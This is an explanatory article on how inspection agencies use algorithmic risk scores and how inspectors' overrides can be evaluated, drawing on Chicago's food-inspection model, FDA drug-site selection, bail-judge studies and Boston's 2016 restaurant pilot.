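# Inspector Discretion and Algorithmic Risk Scores in Public Enforcement

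## How do inspection agencies use risk scores, and what do inspectors still decide?

Inspection is one of the main ways governments enforce rules on food hygiene, building safety, working conditions, drug manufacture and tax. An official visits a premises or examines a file, compares what is there with what the law requires, and acts on any breach. Many agencies now use a risk score to help choose where to send their officials. The score is a number, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a premises, firm or case is to involve a violation or harm. Officials usually keep some inspector discretion, which is the authority to choose whom to inspect, in what order, how thoroughly, and what to do about the findings. A decision that departs from the score's recommendation is called an override.

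Agencies have to choose which premises to inspect because there are far more than they can visit. Norway's labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, made 14,380 inspections in 2025, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*. It reached roughly 5 percent of the country's businesses with employees, which number about 223,000. Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for over 15,000 food establishments, or more than 400 per inspector. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal 2025, and two senior FDA officials (2026) wrote that the number of facilities keeps rising while inspection resources stay finite.

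Agencies used to deal with this shortage by inspecting at fixed intervals. US law once required inspections of domestic drug factories every two years, whatever their record. The FDA began ranking factories by risk in fiscal 2005, according to *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), a manual from its drug centre. In 2012 Congress replaced the fixed interval and required the FDA to inspect on a "risk-based schedule".

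### How records become a ranked list

Chicago's food-inspection model is a convenient example because the city published its code and training data. The health department began using it in January 2015. Its analysts chose to predict critical violations, which are any of 14 faults, such as food held at an unsafe temperature, that pose an immediate health hazard. They then matched each of 17,075 routine inspections, conducted between September 2011 and April 2014, with other facts about the establishment and its surroundings. Inspectors had found at least one critical violation in 14.1 percent of these inspections.

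The data for Chicago's food inspection model came from several city departments. The city's *Food Inspection Forecasting* page lists earlier critical or serious violations, the time since the last inspection, the age of the business, its alcohol and tobacco licences, recent temperatures, and nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints. The data also includes which group of inspectors was involved, an input that later drew criticism.

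To turn the facts into a probability, the analysts used logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆x₁₆

Here p is the probability that an inspection will find a critical violation, each x is one recorded fact, and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure sets the weights so that the probabilities match past results as closely as possible. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) lists the weights. A critical violation at the last inspection has a weight of 0.427, which multiplies the odds of another by about 1.5. That would raise a 14 percent chance to about 20 percent. An alcohol licence has nearly as large a weight, and the inspector groups have the largest weights.

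Some risk scores can rely on expert judgment instead of past data. The FDA's drug centre scores factories on factors such as compliance history, recalls, the number of patients exposed and whether the product must be sterile, and its manual allows each factor to be based on evidence, expert judgment or both.

Agencies rank premises from the highest risk score to the lowest, and the effect of the ranking depends on how many premises they can inspect. Chicago intends to visit every establishment each cycle, so its ranking affects only the order of visits. The FDA assigns as many drug factories for routine inspection each year as its staff can handle, so a factory too far down the ranking gets no routine visit that year.

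Two rates help in judging such a list. The hit rate is the share of inspections that find a violation of the kind sought, and the base rate is the share of all premises that have such a violation, inspected or not. The two can differ widely. In Norway, inspectors found a breach in 74 percent of the 2023 and 2024 inspections whose workload they later rated (Ekle, 2025, *Arbeidstilsynets inspektørvurdering*). This does not mean that 74 percent of Norwegian businesses break the rules, since inspectors went where they expected trouble. A high hit rate may result from good targeting or merely from widespread violations, and only a comparison with the base rate can distinguish the two.

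### The Chicago test of 2014

Chicago tested the model on two months of real inspections before using it. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their normal order and found critical violations at 258, or just under 16 percent. They found 141 of the 258, or 55 percent, in the first half of the period. In a random order, they would have found about half by then, so the department's usual schedule did little better than chance.

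The analysts computed a score for each establishment only afterwards, then rearranged the same 1,637 visits from the highest score to the lowest. This put 178 of the 258 establishments with critical violations, or 69 percent, in the first half, 37 more than in the actual order. The total stayed at 258 because the reordering changed only when inspectors would have found the violations. Kannan and colleagues report that inspectors would have found them an average of 7.4 days earlier, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and some establishments with critical violations would have been inspected later than they actually were.

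This test was a simulation, and no inspector or manager was given a list during it. It assumes that a kitchen with a critical violation on one day in those two months would have had it on any other day in that period, and that everyone follows the list exactly. The result is therefore evidence about how well the model sorts restaurants, but not about what officials do with the sorting. A restaurant pilot examined that question in 2016.

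Chicago's Director of Food Protection draws up the inspection schedule after considering the risk scores together with other expert knowledge and practical constraints. Inspectors do not see the scores. Kannan and colleagues point out that inspectors might still guess that an establishment near the top of the schedule was put there because it seemed risky, and inspect it more strictly.

### Four points of discretion

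*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of this sort of power. Street-level bureaucrats are the public employees who deal with citizens face to face, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. They have too little time, and their rules never quite fit the case. Lipsky argued that the judgments and shortcuts they use to cope become, in effect, the policy the public receives.

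An inspector fits that description well. In inspection work, officials have room for judgment at four points:

- Selection: which premises get a visit at all. A labour inspector who may pick any firm within a target industry has a great deal of this discretion, and an inspector working through an assigned list has almost none.
- Order: which premises come first. In Chicago this belongs to the director who writes the schedule.
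- Thoroughness: how long to stay, what to open, and whether to widen the visit when something looks wrong.
- Sanction: whether a breach calls for advice, an order, a fine or closure.

The agencies' own records contain evidence of the last two. Chicago sorted its inspectors into six groups for the model. In the training data, the group with the highest hit rate found critical violations in 41 percent of its inspections, compared with 2 percent for the lowest. Some of that gap may come from different groups visiting different restaurants. But Kannan and colleagues cite research from other places, including a study of 190 inspectors in Tennessee, that also found wide variation between inspectors. Differences in strictness therefore probably explain part of the gap.

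For each checklist item, Norwegian inspectors must judge whether a breach is serious enough to warrant a formal response. In Ekle's figures, they found breaches in 74 percent of inspections, but only 54 percent ended in an order to put something right, and 4 percent in an administrative fine. Chicago inspectors have less discretion at this stage, because an establishment fails if it has a single critical violation. An inspector who wants to be lenient has to do so earlier, by not recording the fault as critical.

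Agencies normally use a risk score to decide what to inspect and in what order. How thoroughly inspectors inspect and what sanctions they impose still affect the next version of the score, because analysts build it from the inspectors' records.

### Who has the last word in current systems

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 43 uses of AI for tax compliance and fraud detection at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, as of June 2025, 18 of them in operation. In most of these uses, the software produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an IRS official reviews it and decides whether to pursue the audit or investigation.

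That arrangement depends on having enough officials. After the staff cuts of 2025, one IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritizing tax returns, because the programme might no longer have the people to conduct the audits. Fewer audits also mean fewer recorded outcomes with which to train or correct a model. The IRS had already begun training newer selection models on current tax returns instead of past audit results, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) examined this practice in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) and recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine its models. Without those results, the agency has little evidence for judging whether an official was right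 to reject a model's recommendation.

The FDA gives its inspectors much less say over which drug factories they visit. Under the manual, last updated in August 2025, one office runs the model and issues the list, and another plans and carries out the inspections. Some exceptions apply before the list goes out. For instance, a factory that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list regardless of score, and one under an import alert comes off. If the inspecting office later wants a site removed, it must ask, and the office that runs the model investigates the reason. The manual describes removals for factual causes: a recent inspection has already covered the site, the factory has closed, or it no longer makes drugs for the US market. It sets out no procedure for an inspector who thinks the score is too high.

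In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model (software that reads and writes text), and announced that staff were already using it to identify high-priority inspection targets. In the announcement, the agency did not describe how Elsa does this or who decides on the result.

In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day inspections at lower-risk sites. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026) quotes Commissioner Marty Makary describing these as facilities that "our AI is identifying as low risk". The FDA's press release (2026) is more restrained, referring to risk-based criteria such as product type and earlier inspection results. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency also launched Elsa 4.0 on the day of that release, with features that staff can use to evaluate a site's compliance.

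Investigators in the pilot decide how thorough to be, regardless of who picks the sites. They may widen or lengthen a visit, and in some of the roughly 46 assessments completed by late April, they found reason to stay longer than a day. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that leadership turnover has put the pace of the agency's AI plans in doubt, so it is uncertain how far the agency will take these efforts.

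At the other end of the range, inspectors at Norway's labour inspectorate largely choose individual firms themselves, within the priorities and target groups that management sets. EU-OSHA's *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), a case study from the European Union's workplace-safety agency, describes inspectors combining tip-offs and official reports with their own expertise. The inspectorate has developed a tool for targeting high-risk companies, which EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* presents as fairly precise. But Ekle, writing from inside the inspectorate in 2025, describes how firms are chosen without mentioning any score.

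Inspectors there said the firm had been a good choice for the visit's purpose in 96 percent of 17,578 post-visit ratings from 2023 and 2024. Ekle concedes that the question in practice invites them to confirm their own decision, and the ratings are weak evidence on whether other firms would have been better choices. The same form also asks whether the firm needs another visit soon, and those answers may be more useful. Inspectors gave one for 63 percent of eligible inspections in 2024, and Ekle thinks that planners who used these answers more systematically would get more hits and fewer wasted trips.

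### Under-reliance and over-reliance

Officials who have the last word can rely on a risk score too little or too much. Under-reliance means departing from the score when following it would have given a better expected result. For example, a manager might move a high-scoring restaurant to the end of the schedule because its dining room looks smart. If smart-looking restaurants fail as often as others with the same score, the manager has discarded useful information without gaining any, and any violation in that kitchen goes uncorrected for weeks longer.

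Over-reliance means following the score when information available to the official should have led them to override it. Suppose an investigator on a one-day visit to a drug factory scored as low risk notices residue on equipment that the factory's log lists as clean. The score could not have reflected the residue. If the investigator still leaves on time because the site is rated low risk, they have relied on the score too much.

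## How can you tell whether an inspector relies on a score too little or too much?

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which an official does what the score recommends. It is the easiest figure for an agency to compute, but by itself it does not show whether the official relies on the score well. Suppose two inspectors each follow the ranked list for 90 percent of their visits. One departs from it only after a credible complaint and finds violations at premises far down the list, while the other departs from it to avoid long drives. Only the first inspector improves on the list, though both have the same agreement rate.

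Agreement with an algorithm can also rise without improving results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied American bail judges, who decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Just before a competitive election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

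### What an override gains or loses

A better test compares the premises an inspector added with the ones they gave up. Suppose an agency can make n visits and the score recommends n premises. The inspector drops k of these and visits k others instead. The other n − k premises are on both lists and yield the same number of hits either way, so they cancel out. That leaves:

gain = k × (hit rate of those added − hit rate of those dropped)

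The hit rate for the sites the inspector dropped is the share of visits to them that would have found a violation. A positive gain means the inspector's overrides found violations that the list would have missed, and a negative gain means the inspector relied on the score too little.

In an invented example, an inspector drops 20 recommended premises and adds 20 others. Visits to the dropped premises would have found violations at 30 percent of them, or 6 hits. Visits to the added premises find violations at 20 percent, or 4 hits. The overrides therefore lose the agency two hits, since 20 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −2. If the base rate is 14 percent, the inspector might still look successful, because a 20 percent hit rate is well above what random visits would achieve, even though the visits they replaced would have found more violations.

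Twenty swaps are too few to judge an inspector by. If both groups had a true hit rate of 25 percent, chance alone would make them differ by at least two hits more than half the time. With about 150 premises in each group, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 percentage points, and a gap of 10 points starts to be evidence of a real difference. Most agencies would have to pool overrides across many months or many inspectors to reach that number.

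The formula also counts every hit equally, and weighting violations by severity can reverse the result. Suppose the 6 violations at the dropped premises were all minor, with a weight of 1 each, while 2 of the 4 at the added premises were serious, with a weight of 5 each, and the other 2 were minor. The added premises then score 12 and the dropped premises 6, so the overrides were worth making. An agency should set the weights before it looks at the results, because someone who chooses them afterwards can defend almost any set of overrides.

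An agency can measure over-reliance with the same subtraction, applied to swaps the inspector did not make. Suppose an inspector repeatedly hears credible complaints about unlisted restaurants but keeps to the list anyway. The loss is the hit rate of those restaurants minus the hit rate of the premises the inspector visited instead. To calculate it, the agency needs a record of what the inspector knew at the time and where they went.

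### Selective labels

An agency can calculate the hit rate of the added premises from its own files, but usually not that of the dropped ones, because nobody visited them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which outcomes are known only for the cases that officials chose. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same obstacle in enforcement, where an agency discovers a restaurant's violations only by inspecting it and a taxpayer's true debt only by an audit.

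In the invented case, the 20 dropped premises could have produced 0 to 20 hits. Without more information, we know only that the gain from the overrides is between +4 and −16 hits.

Results from visited premises with the same scores can stand in for the missing results only if the inspector's reasons for dropping a premises are unrelated to whether it has a violation. Suppose the inspector dropped a restaurant because its new owner had just refitted the kitchen. That is private information, meaning a relevant fact that the model's data do not contain. Judging the restaurant by visited ones with the same score would then make it look worse than it was and make a sensible override look like a mistake.

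*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this limit. When officials see facts that the algorithm lacks, the paper derives only a range of possible results. A single estimate requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the official's choice is unrelated to the outcome. This rules out the knowledge that might justify an override. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews another approach, which is to assume a negative outcome wherever several officials consistently reject a case. The equivalent in inspection would be to assume that premises everyone skips are clean, which would hide any blind spot the inspectors share.

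How many inspection results are missing depends on how much an agency inspects. Chicago visits most food establishments twice a year and lower-risk ones once a year or every other year, according to Kannan and colleagues. When the city moves a restaurant down the schedule, it therefore lacks only the result an earlier visit would have given. Norway's labour inspectorate has no recent result for most of the firms its inspectors pass over.

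### Recovering the missing results

The most direct remedy is to visit a random sample of the dropped premises. Their hit rate estimates the missing half of the formula, whatever the inspectors' reasons for dropping them. These visits waste fairly little inspection time, because the score rated the premises as risky and many will have violations. Checking for over-reliance wastes more, since the agency must also sample premises with low scores, where most visits find nothing. Henderson and colleagues describe the general trade-off as one between exploiting what an agency already knows and exploring to learn more.

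Agencies that cannot add visits may be able to use differences in strictness between officials. This works only if cases reach officials at random, so that each faces the same mix on average. Lakkaraju and colleagues applied a method called contraction to bail decisions. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The analyst removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the share still released matches a stricter judge's, then compares the algorithm's misconduct rate with that judge's. In inspection, the inspector who visits the largest share of their premises takes the place of the most lenient judge.

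A third approach is to choose at random whether officials see the score in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show why this partly solves the problem of not observing missed violations. The two groups of cases contain the same share of violations on average, and every violation is either found or missed. If officials who see the score find ten more violations, they must also miss ten fewer, and nobody has to visit the missed premises to know it. The design shows whether the score helps officials, but it gives only a range for how well the score would perform alone.

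Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and release without a deposit. The judge went against the algorithm's recommendation in just over 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce the share of wrong decisions. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The data are interim, and whether the judge or the algorithm does better depends on how heavily one weighs needless bail against misconduct after release.

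### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures overrides in the most detail. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommended detention for the defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total.

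The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They detained 12 percent of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, which gives a clear standard for judging their decisions.

A judge may override an algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. To avoid treating this preference as an error, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

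difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only released defendants. The difference between them is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff for release. A positive difference means the judge chose the wrong people to release. This comparison serves the same purpose as the fixed number of visits in the override formula.

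The judge's own misconduct rate is in the court records. The algorithm's is not, because some of the people it would have released were in jail. Angelova and colleagues recover it in four steps:

1. They take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff. The court rotates judges through shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place come before different judges more or less at random.
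2. For each judge, they plot the share of this group that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They fit a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. The value there estimates what would have happened if every defendant below the cutoff had gone free, which is what the algorithm would have done.
4. They repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges used.

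An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had picked at random whom to release, though a standard error of 14 points makes that figure much less certain. The judges also appear to have done worse than random on average, since misconduct was 15.9 percent among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released.

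The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and this does not seem to be luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise. The main result changed little under different assumptions. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87 percent of all judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91 percent. They kept the 90 percent figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

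Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones with confidence, so the researchers compared a group of likely high performers with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, party and having a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

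The groups seem to differ in how they use private information. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, so both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own behaviour and the weaker judges underperformed theirs, so whatever judges added to the recorded facts improved decisions in the first group and worsened them in the second.

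The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a hearing at which another defendant faced a charge of homicide or serious violence committed while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not measurably change. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. This evidence on why the weaker judges did worse is only suggestive, since the study did not include an experiment on what judges know.

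The Dane County result seems to contradict these findings, because the algorithm there did worse than the judge. The results may conflict partly because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still do badly if its cutoff is too strict or too lenient. Inspection is closer to the comparison at equal release rates, because staffing usually fixes the number of visits.

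### What carries over from bail to inspection

The same reasoning applies well to inspectors. An agency should compare each inspector with the score at the same number of visits, and should expect large differences between inspectors. It should not take a low override rate as a sign of skill, since the better and worse judges had similar rates. The 90 percent figure does not apply to inspectors, because these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. An inspector may have walked through the premises several times and know much more that the score leaves out.

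The method for recovering missing outcomes is harder to apply to inspections. Angelova and colleagues consider it suitable where cases reach officials more or less at random and where the officials' objective is known and well measured. Inspectors often keep the same district or industry for years, so differences in their results may reflect differences in the premises they inspect. An agency may also send inspectors to answer complaints or deter violations across a whole trade, and a hit rate measures those aims poorly.

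This method is also harder to use when inspectors visit few of their firms. The judges released 83 percent of defendants overall, and some released more than 95 percent, so the line had to extend only a short way to reach 100 percent. In an agency whose inspectors each visit about 5 percent of their firms, the line would have to extend across the other 95 percent with no data, so random visits are the better tool there.

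The greatest difference between inspections and bail decisions is that an inspector decides whether a fault counts as a violation, while a bail judge does not decide whether a defendant later misses court. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) shows how the wide gap in strictness between Chicago's inspector groups affected the city's risk score. Because the group was one of the model's inputs, an establishment due for a visit from a strict group was likely to get a high score regardless of its own record.

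Differences in strictness between inspectors can spoil the override test. If a lenient inspector visits the added kitchens and a strict colleague visits the dropped ones, the overrides will look bad even if both groups are equally dirty. The agency can guard against this by having the same inspectors visit both groups without telling them which is which.

### How often to follow the score, and in which cases

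Laboratory researchers usually measure reliance one case at a time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that researchers must record the person's own decision before showing the advice. If that decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

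These definitions fit risk scores poorly because they make the quality of advice depend on the outcome. If a score correctly gives each restaurant in a group a 30 percent chance of a violation, inspectors will find no violation on about seven in ten visits. An inspector who followed the score and found no violation over-relied on it only if they had good reason to go elsewhere.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use expected results instead. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the algorithm when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare four expected results:

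- R is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees all the available information and always picks the recommendation with the better prospects.
- R₀ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the algorithm or always following the person.
- Rᵐ is the best result possible for someone who follows the algorithm exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the result the real person achieves.

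The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the two sources can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the algorithm too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The term does not refer to discrimination against groups of people.

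Suppose, as an invented example, that an inspector and a score choose different premises for 100 visits. In 60 of these cases the inspector has only a hunch, and their choice has a 20 percent chance of a hit, against 30 percent for the score's. In the other 40 the inspector has a credible tip-off, and their choice has a 50 percent chance, against 30 percent for the score's. An ideal inspector would follow the score when they have only a hunch and their own choice when they have a tip-off, and would expect 18 + 20 = 38 hits. Always following the score would give 30 expected hits and never following it would give 32, so good judgment about when to follow it can add 6 hits to the better of those two results.

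Inspectors A and B each follow the score in 20 of the tip-off cases. Inspector A follows it in 40 of the 60 hunch cases, and Inspector B follows it in all 60.

| | Times the score is followed | Expected hits | Hits lost through reliance level | Hits lost through choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal inspector | 60 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspector A | 60 | 32 | 0 | 6 |
| Inspector B | 80 | 34 | 4 | 0 |

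Inspector A follows the score exactly as often as the ideal inspector but gets none of the benefit that judgment could have added. A relies on the score too much in 20 tip-off cases and too little in 20 hunch cases, and these errors cancel out in the overall rate. Inspector B follows the score too often but finds more violations than A. Advice to trust the score a little less could help B but not A, who needs a better way to recognize which cases are exceptions.

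Guo and colleagues found A's problem when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people follow advice more without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

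*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information people leave unused when they try to detect faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value that perfect use of all the information could have added. People's decisions contained about 15 percent without the AI's help and about 30 percent with it, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

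*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an algorithm's signal alone from its value when combined with what the person already knows. A more accurate score may add little if it draws mostly on past violations that the inspector remembers. It may even mislead an inspector who treats the score and the memory as independent warnings.

To use any of these measures, an agency would have to ask inspectors for their own choice before showing them the score, and few agencies do this in ordinary work. Asking first may also change how inspectors rely on the score. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the algorithm's from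 the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

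## What happened when restaurant inspectors were handed an algorithm's list?

In February and March 2016, inspectors at Boston's Inspectional Services Department listed the restaurants they planned to visit. They then received a longer list, which mixed those restaurants with others that two statistical models had ranked as likely to have violations. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports that both models predicted violations better than the inspectors did. Inspectors often overrode the models, partly to serve the department's other aims, but this did not improve outcomes.

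A 2022 draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives the design and the figures in detail. It does not name the city, but Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) had named Boston in a still earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*

Before the pilot, Boston had 18 inspectors for 3,043 restaurants, according to *Crunching data for a cause*, an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). The department divided the city into 22 wards and moved inspectors to a new ward every two years, so they would get to know the restaurants without growing too close to the owners. Inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment in their ward at least twice a year, but they reached only 40 percent of them. They decided for themselves which restaurant in the ward to visit next.

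### The prediction contest of 2015

The more elaborate of the two models came from a public contest, with prize money from the review website Yelp. Entrants received the records of 34,879 Boston inspections since 2006, along with Yelp's reviews, ratings and business details for the same restaurants. They had to predict how many violations inspectors would find at each restaurant. More than 700 people signed up and 23 submitted final algorithms. The organizers scored these against 364 inspections that the city carried out over the following six weeks, so entrants could not have fitted their algorithms to the results.

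Both the contest and the later pilot used a points system for violations:

- A Level I violation, such as standing water or a building defect, counts 1 point.
- A Level II violation, such as fruit flies, counts 2 points because it is more likely to contaminate food or make someone ill.
- A Level III violation is a risk factor for food-borne illness and counts 5 points. Insufficient refrigeration is one example, and a menu without an allergen advisory is another.

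The points add up to the restaurant's number of weighted violations, which ranged from 0 to 60 in Boston's inspections between 2007 and 2015.

Inspectors found 3,604 weighted violations in the 364 test inspections. In *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) estimate that the same number of visits would have yielded 5,406 (50 percent more) if the city had followed the winning algorithm, and 4,756 (32 percent more) with the runner-up. Like Chicago's 2014 test, this was a simulation, but Boston's algorithms could also pick restaurants that nobody had visited in those six weeks, so the researchers had to estimate what an inspector would have found there.

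Boston chose the runner-up algorithm for its pilot because it expected that one to be much easier to run in-house. The algorithm's designer was Qingchen Wang, a doctoral student who had noticed that many restaurants do not clean up after a failed inspection, according to *Announcing the results of our Keeping It Fresh competition*, a post by the contest's host, DrivenData. Wang's model is a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random portions of the data and averages their predictions. Boston's version had 1,001 trees.

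### How the pilot worked

The pilot ran for four periods of about two weeks each. In the first two periods, the city drew up the lists in these steps:

1. The head inspector asked all inspectors to rank restaurants in their ward in the order they intended to inspect them. They typically ranked 15 to 21.
2. The city's data team produced two more rankings for the ward. The simple model ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. The Yelp model was the random forest, which used past violations together with reviews, ratings, price range, opening hours and similar details.
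3. The team took equal numbers of top-ranked restaurants from the three rankings, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into random order.
4. Each inspector received the shuffled list, called a docket, with a request to work down it in sequence.

The dockets left out restaurants with a recent complaint, repeat visits after a failed inspection, and high-risk places such as hospitals, all of which the department handled separately.

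The city presented the docket as a "new way of doing inspections". Inspectors knew that the data team had used data to add restaurants where violations seemed more likely. The city did not tell them that an algorithm had picked those restaurants, because it wanted to avoid algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment to a more accurate model.

Because the docket was in random order, an inspector who worked down it and ran out of time would have visited roughly the same share of restaurants from each source. If the shares differ widely, the inspectors were choosing which restaurants to visit.

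### What the inspectors did

Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the dockets, about 20 per inspector. For their main comparison, Glaeser and colleagues kept the 674 restaurants in the top 20 of at least one of the three rankings. Inspectors visited 280 of these.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average weighted violations found |
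|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple model only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Yelp model only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one of the three | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant from their own list as one that only a model had ranked highly. Nearly all of them favoured their own choices.

The restaurants inspectors chose themselves were also cleaner. They averaged 6.8 points, about the total for one Level II and one Level III violation, while the restaurants from either model had roughly one more Level III violation. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the gap are about 2.6 to 7.5 points for the Yelp model and 1.7 to 8.1 for the simple one. The gap stayed between 4.0 and 4.9 points when the researchers changed the cutoff from the top 20 to the top 10, 15, 25 or 30, or used all the visited restaurants.

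These figures give a rough estimate of how many violations inspectors missed by overriding the docket, assuming that the unvisited restaurants in each row of the table were as dirty as the visited ones. The 280 visits found about 2,580 weighted violations. If inspectors had spread the same number of visits evenly over the 674 restaurants, as planned in the docket, they would have found about 2,890, or 12 percent more. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one model ranked in its top 20, they would have found about 3,640, or 41 percent more. Even an inspector who followed the docket exactly would therefore have missed most of the possible gain, because the inspectors' own choices made up so much of the docket.

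### Why the pilot could not separate the two models

The restaurants from the Yelp model had 0.15 more weighted violations on average than those from the simple model. That comparison is based on 57 visits, and its confidence interval runs from −3.8 to 4.1 points, so either model could have been better by almost a full Level III violation. There is firmer evidence that an average of past violations, which any department with inspection records can calculate in a spreadsheet, identified dirtier restaurants than the inspectors' lists did.

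Other research gives some reason to expect only a modest benefit from reviews. In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, Altenburger and Ho re-examined an influential study from Seattle, in which Yelp reviews had appeared to predict unhygienic restaurants. The original study used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, those with extremely high or low scores, and its result was sensitive to that selection. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, a study of New York City restaurants, found that reviews reveal information about the aspects of hygiene that customers experience directly but little about the rest. INFORMS's June 2026 press release about that study, *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?*, gives pests, spoiled food and food temperature as examples of what diners notice.

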